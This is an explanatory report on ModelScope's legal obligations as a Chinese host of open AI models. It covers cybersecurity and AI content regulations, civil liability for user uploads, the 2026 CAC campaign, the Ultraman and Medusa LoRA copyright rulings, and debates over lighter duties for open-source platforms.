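As a host, ModelScope has legal duties even when it generates no content itself. The most general ones come from the Cybersecurity Law, which covers the whole site, and the Civil Code, which determines when a host shares liability for harm its users cause.

The book chapter *Platform Responsibility with Chinese Characteristics* (2025) explains that the two laws set different standards. Regulators may hold a platform strictly liable for some banned content, especially political content. But if a user's upload infringes a private person's rights, the platform can avoid liability for damages by acting promptly once that person notifies it.

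### From identity checks to reports

The real-name requirement for uploaders is in Article 26 of the Cybersecurity Law, as numbered since January 2026. A site must refuse service to anyone who withholds their identity. For services that generate content, Article 9 of the deep synthesis provisions lists acceptable ways to verify identity, including a mobile phone number, an identity card number and a company's registration code.

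If a Studio counts as an application, Article 13 of the deep synthesis provisions requires ModelScope to check the Studio's filing, and to warn, suspend, reject or remove apps that break the rules. Article 7 of the labelling measures also requires it to ask whether an app generates content and, if so, to check the developer's labelling documents. Huawei added a special review of filings and labelling to its app store in 2026, according to Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026).

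Applying Article 13 strictly would force ModelScope to exclude many small demos or help their authors register, since probably few Studios have their own filings or registrations.

Article 6 of the labelling measures applies to sites that spread content, which could include the sample pictures on a LoRA's page. The site must check each file's metadata for a hidden label and, if it finds one, tell viewers that AI made the content. If there is no hidden label but the uploader declares the picture AI-generated, the site should tell viewers that it may be AI-generated. If the site only detects signs of AI generation, it should describe the picture as suspected AI content.

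Article 51 of the Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to set up a complaints channel and handle complaints promptly. Article 15 of the Interim Measures also requires service providers to publish their handling procedure and response times.

Articles 1195 and 1196 of the Civil Code set out a procedure for complaints about private rights. A rights holder sends the host a notice with preliminary evidence and their real identity. The host forwards the notice to the uploader and takes measures suited to the evidence and the type of service, such as deleting or blocking a file. The uploader can reply with evidence that there is no infringement, which the host passes on to the rights holder. If the rights holder then neither complains to the authorities nor sues within a reasonable time, the host must lift the measures.

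Article 49 of the Cybersecurity Law requires a network operator that discovers banned content to stop transmitting it immediately, remove it, prevent it from spreading, keep records and report to the authorities. The 2025 amendment raised the maximum fine for failing to do so to 10 million yuan in cases with especially serious consequences.

This article is easy to apply to a dataset full of extremist texts but harder to apply to a model, because it covers "information" that the law bans from publication, and model weights are not readable text or images. A regulator could still treat a model made to produce banned content as banned information, but the article sets no threshold for how likely a model must be to produce such content before the host has to remove it.

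### Removing a model and correcting it

Article 14 of the Interim Measures requires a service provider that finds illegal content to stop generating and transmitting it, delete it, correct the problem through measures such as further training of the model, and report to the authorities. If a user exploits the service for illegal activity, the provider must warn, restrict or cut off that user, and must also keep records and report to the authorities.

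If an image model turns an innocent-looking prompt into a banned picture, a developer that also runs the model as a service has to do more than delete the picture, because the same prompt may produce another. The developer can retrain the model and replace it for all users at once. A site that only offers the weights for download has no equivalent duty under Article 14 and normally couldn't retrain the author's model anyway, but it can withdraw the file and ask the author for a corrected version.

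API-Inference is harder to classify, because ModelScope probably acts as the provider of models that other people built. Article 14 gives retraining as an example of a correction, so ModelScope could reasonably argue that filtering prompts and outputs also counts. If the filters fail, it can stop running the model.

Removal prevents new downloads from ModelScope, but people who already have the files can keep using them, adapt them or upload them elsewhere. DeepSeek acknowledged this in a risk policy published on 3 December 2026. Yicai's *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (2026) reported that the company loses some control over how a model is used once it releases the weights, which do not include the safeguards on its own servers. DeepSeek therefore tests models without those safeguards before an open release. A developer can delay a release after such tests, but a host often sees a model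 only when it is ready to publish.

### The 2026 campaign

Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026) reported that the CAC announced a four-month national campaign against AI misuse on 30 April 2026. The campaign is part of the Qinglang ("clear and bright") series, in which the CAC directs its local offices and online platforms to deal with a list of problems.

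An English version of the notice appears in GMT8 Press' *The Cyberspace Administration of China deploys the special action*. The last of seven problems for the first phase is poor security management of open-source models. The CAC criticised open-source communities for three failings:

- they had no mechanisms for verifying identities and managing security
- they had no effective review or emergency response for uploaded datasets and model code
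- they did not deal promptly with high-risk datasets or open-source models

The notice shows that the CAC expects hosts to handle dangerous models as well as banned text and pictures. But it doesn't define "high-risk", set a deadline for removal or specify how a host should review a model. A campaign notice also isn't a new law, so a penalty would still need a basis in existing rules, though China Policy concludes that hosts can now be penalised for failing to handle dangerous models.

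Detailed guidance on emergencies is aimed at service providers. Just Security describes a December 2024 draft guide that sorts security incidents at generative AI services by severity and sets out steps for monitoring, warning and response. A host could use parts of it, but it is written for operators that control the model.

In the first phase, authorities took action against more than 14,000 AI products, including websites, apps and agents, and 26,000 accounts. They also removed over 6 million pieces of content, 1,300 AI-related goods and nine open-source datasets. By comparison, the first phase of the 2025 campaign led to the removal of about 3,500 products, according to The Next Web's *China launches months-long campaign against AI misuse targeting deepfakes, fraud, and disinformation* (2026).

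The CAC did not identify the nine datasets or their hosts, and it reported no removals of open models. ModelScope alone has nearly 30,000 datasets, so nine is very few. Hosts may have removed others that the CAC did not count, but the published results suggest that open-source sites were a minor target.

The CAC also credited Alibaba with improving its digital fingerprint matching and keyword blocking, which made its detection of illegal content more accurate. The CAC didn't say which Alibaba services had improved. They may have included ModelScope, but Alibaba also runs shopping sites, where the same tools could find banned AI goods.

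Open-source communities don't appear in the second-phase results, published on 2 September. By then authorities had removed 5.61 million items and acted against 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps, according to Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026). The cases involving AI agents are still relevant to Studios. On several platforms the CAC found agents with pornographic material in their cover pictures, descriptions and conversations. It said platforms that refused to fix such problems would face warnings, fines, removal from app stores or closure.

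### The Hangzhou Ultraman case

The court case closest to ModelScope's situation concerned Ultraman, a Japanese science fiction hero. The defendant, Hangzhou Shuimu Intelligent Technology, ran a site that Mondaq's *Landmark Ruling on AI-Generated Content and Copyright Infringement in China* calls Tentacle AI, a literal translation of its Chinese name. Users uploaded pictures of Ultraman to train a LoRA for one of the site's base models. Others could download the LoRA or combine it with a base model on the site to make new pictures of the character.

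The rights holder, Shanghai Xinchuanghua Cultural Development, sued in February 2024. It asked for 300,000 yuan, the deletion of related models and training data, and a block on the character's name across the site, according to CMS's *Shanghai Xinchuanghua Cultural Development Co. Ltd. v Hangzhou Shuimu Intelligent Technology*. The defendant replied that it offered neutral tools and that users had supplied all the Ultraman material.

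The Hangzhou Internet Court first considered direct infringement, which would have required the company itself to put the protected work online. It found no evidence that the company had done so, alone or jointly with its users. It then considered contributory infringement, which means helping someone else infringe and requires fault.

China IP Law Update's *Hangzhou Internet Court* reports that the court found the company at fault because it should have known about these particular models. Ultraman is famous, and his image was visible on the LoRAs' covers and on the site's home page, under "Recommendations" and "IP Works". A LoRA also reproduces a character more reliably than an ordinary image model, whose output is harder to predict. The court did not require the company to check every training picture in advance.

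The court also held the company's profit against it. The company sold memberships and points and rewarded users for publishing models. The court contrasted it with the provider of an open-source base model because the company earned money directly from what people generated.

The company's terms said it did not review uploads. According to Hogan Lovells, the evidence also did not clearly show that the company had put a complaint channel in an obvious place. After the lawsuit began, the company blocked some of the material and introduced intellectual property reviews. The court took these steps as proof that the company could have acted earlier.

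In September 2024 the court awarded 30,000 yuan, about $4,200, for losses and expenses. It ordered the company to delete the infringing pictures and LoRAs, but refused to order the wider deletion of user data. The rights holder appealed, arguing that the company had also competed unfairly. The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court rejected this argument in December and upheld the judgment. It counted the company's late measures in its favour, since they suggested that the business did not aim for an unfair advantage.

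Just Security writes that the court also found the company had violated two AI regulations, the Interim Measures and the deep synthesis provisions, but Hogan Lovells, CMS and China IP Law Update describe only copyright and unfair competition issues. Because these accounts differ, the case is weak evidence of how a court would apply those regulations to a host.

### Rulings in Guangzhou and Shanghai

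The same rights holder had already won a case at the Guangzhou Internet Court in February 2024. The defendant's website generated Ultraman pictures on request, using another company's model through an interface. The court held the operator directly liable for copying and adapting the character. The award was smaller, at 10,000 yuan (Chambers, *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*, 2026). The court expected the operator to provide a complaint channel, warn users about infringement and label generated pictures clearly.

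The Hangzhou case concerned material that users had made and published, so the operator's liability depended on what it should have known about that material. In the Guangzhou case, the operator was liable for pictures its own service had produced, even though it had not trained the model.

A third case shows how a host can avoid liability. In November 2025 the Jinshan District People's Court in Shanghai ruled on a LoRA of Medusa, a character from *Battle Through the Heavens*. According to *A Cultural Co., Ltd. v. A AI Company*, a user named Li had copied the character's original expression while preparing, training and publishing the LoRA for commercial purposes. Li had to pay 50,000 yuan. The platform was not liable because it had met its takedown obligations, according to the OECD's *Shanghai Court Rules User Liable for AI-Generated Copyright Infringement* (2025), although that summary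 is AI-generated.

### How the rulings might apply to ModelScope

These judgments do not bind other Chinese courts, but they give some idea of which facts a court would examine. The table compares ModelScope with the Hangzhou platform.

| Fact in the Hangzhou case | Situation on ModelScope |
|---|---|
| Users published LoRAs for others to download | The same |
| The site ran the LoRAs to make pictures | The same for LoRAs on API-Inference, but not for those offered only as downloads |
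| Covers and samples showed the character | Possible, depending on the author's page |
| The home page promoted the infringing models | Depends on what ModelScope promotes; it also chooses which models to run on API-Inference |
| The site charged users and rewarded them for publishing models | ModelScope describes itself as non-profit and advertises free API calls, though it may bring customers to Alibaba Cloud |
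| The company began reviews only after the lawsuit | ModelScope doesn't explain its content review |

ModelScope's risk is greatest when it runs a LoRA that openly advertises a famous character. Its staff have had a chance to see the page before adding the model, and its computers produce the pictures. A court could follow the reasoning in the Hangzhou case or, as in the Guangzhou case, treat ModelScope as the direct infringer. Free access would weaken the argument about profit but wouldn't remove the other grounds for fault.

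The risk is much lower for a general image model that ModelScope only offers for download. Such a model may be able to generate images of Ultraman, but nothing on its page suggests infringement and its output is less predictable. The risk would rise if a rights holder sent a notice about a specific file, because ModelScope could no longer say that it didn't know. Under Article 1197 of the Civil Code, a host that knows or should know of an infringement and fails to take necessary measures is jointly liable with the user.

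CMS reports that the Hangzhou courts favoured a more lenient standard for training than for the use of generated content, and sees the case as a breakthrough for fair use in AI training. Hogan Lovells is more cautious and says fair use could apply as a defence in theory. The Shanghai court counted copying while training a LoRA as part of Li's infringement, so a LoRA's author shouldn't assume that training on a protected character is lawful.

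### The argument for lighter duties

Fu Hongyu, who directs the AI governance centre at Alibaba's research institute, argued in June 2025 that China should regulate open-source AI more lightly than closed services. According to China Policy, he wants regulators to classify open-source AI by risk and to divide responsibility between developers, deployers, platforms and users. He also argues that scrutiny by an open community already limits risks, a claim also made in ModelScope's own report.

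There is a practical case for his approach. A small developer who releases weights for free has no income to pay for compliance staff, and may publish abroad if Chinese sites become too demanding. Separate duties for platforms would also fill a gap in the current rules.

The main objection is that hosts might leave harmful models online. The Hangzhou company could have blocked infringing LoRAs but didn't until the rights holder sued. Community scrutiny is also a weak substitute for moderation when a model's users want the harmful output. Somebody who downloads a LoRA to make fake nude pictures of a classmate is unlikely to report it. Fu says that lighter regulation would not mean leaving risks unchecked, but that depends on which duties hosts would keep.

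Fu's proposal would leave most of the responsibility with uploaders and deployers, which would reduce ModelScope's costs and legal risk. His employer, Alibaba, therefore has a clear interest in this debate, though that doesn't make his arguments wrong.

Even state media treat the division of responsibility as unsettled. In July 2026 Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account of the state broadcaster CCTV, asked who should handle security flaws, serious incidents and modified versions after an open release. It supported openness but proposed access controls and safety tests for high-risk capabilities. These measures would still require someone to decide which models are high-risk before a host publishes them.

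### Draft laws and the platform standard

Legal scholars have proposed answers in drafts for a national AI law. *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, June 2025) proposes licences for AI activities on a restricted list and registration for others. It also includes incentives for open source and a safe harbour that would limit liability for generative AI in some cases. A Fu Hongyu, probably the person mentioned earlier, is a co-author.

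A rival draft by scholars sets out when AI developers, providers and users would be liable for misuse, and would allow most training on copyrighted material, according to CSET's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*. Neither draft has legal force. On 31 July 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning body, said it would speed up work on an AI law but gave no date for one, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026).

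The draft national standard on technical requirements for open-source model platforms could affect ModelScope sooner. Its drafters include Alibaba Cloud, the China Electronics Standardisation Institute, the OpenAtom Foundation and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Alibaba also helped found OpenAtom, a non-profit that supports open-source projects.

The Hangzhou court asked whether the company had taken measures that matched the technology available at the time. In a later case, a judge could use even a voluntary standard to decide what a model platform should reasonably have done. If the standard sets low requirements for reviewing uploads, ModelScope could cite its compliance as evidence of reasonable care, while stricter requirements would help a rights holder show that a host had done too little.
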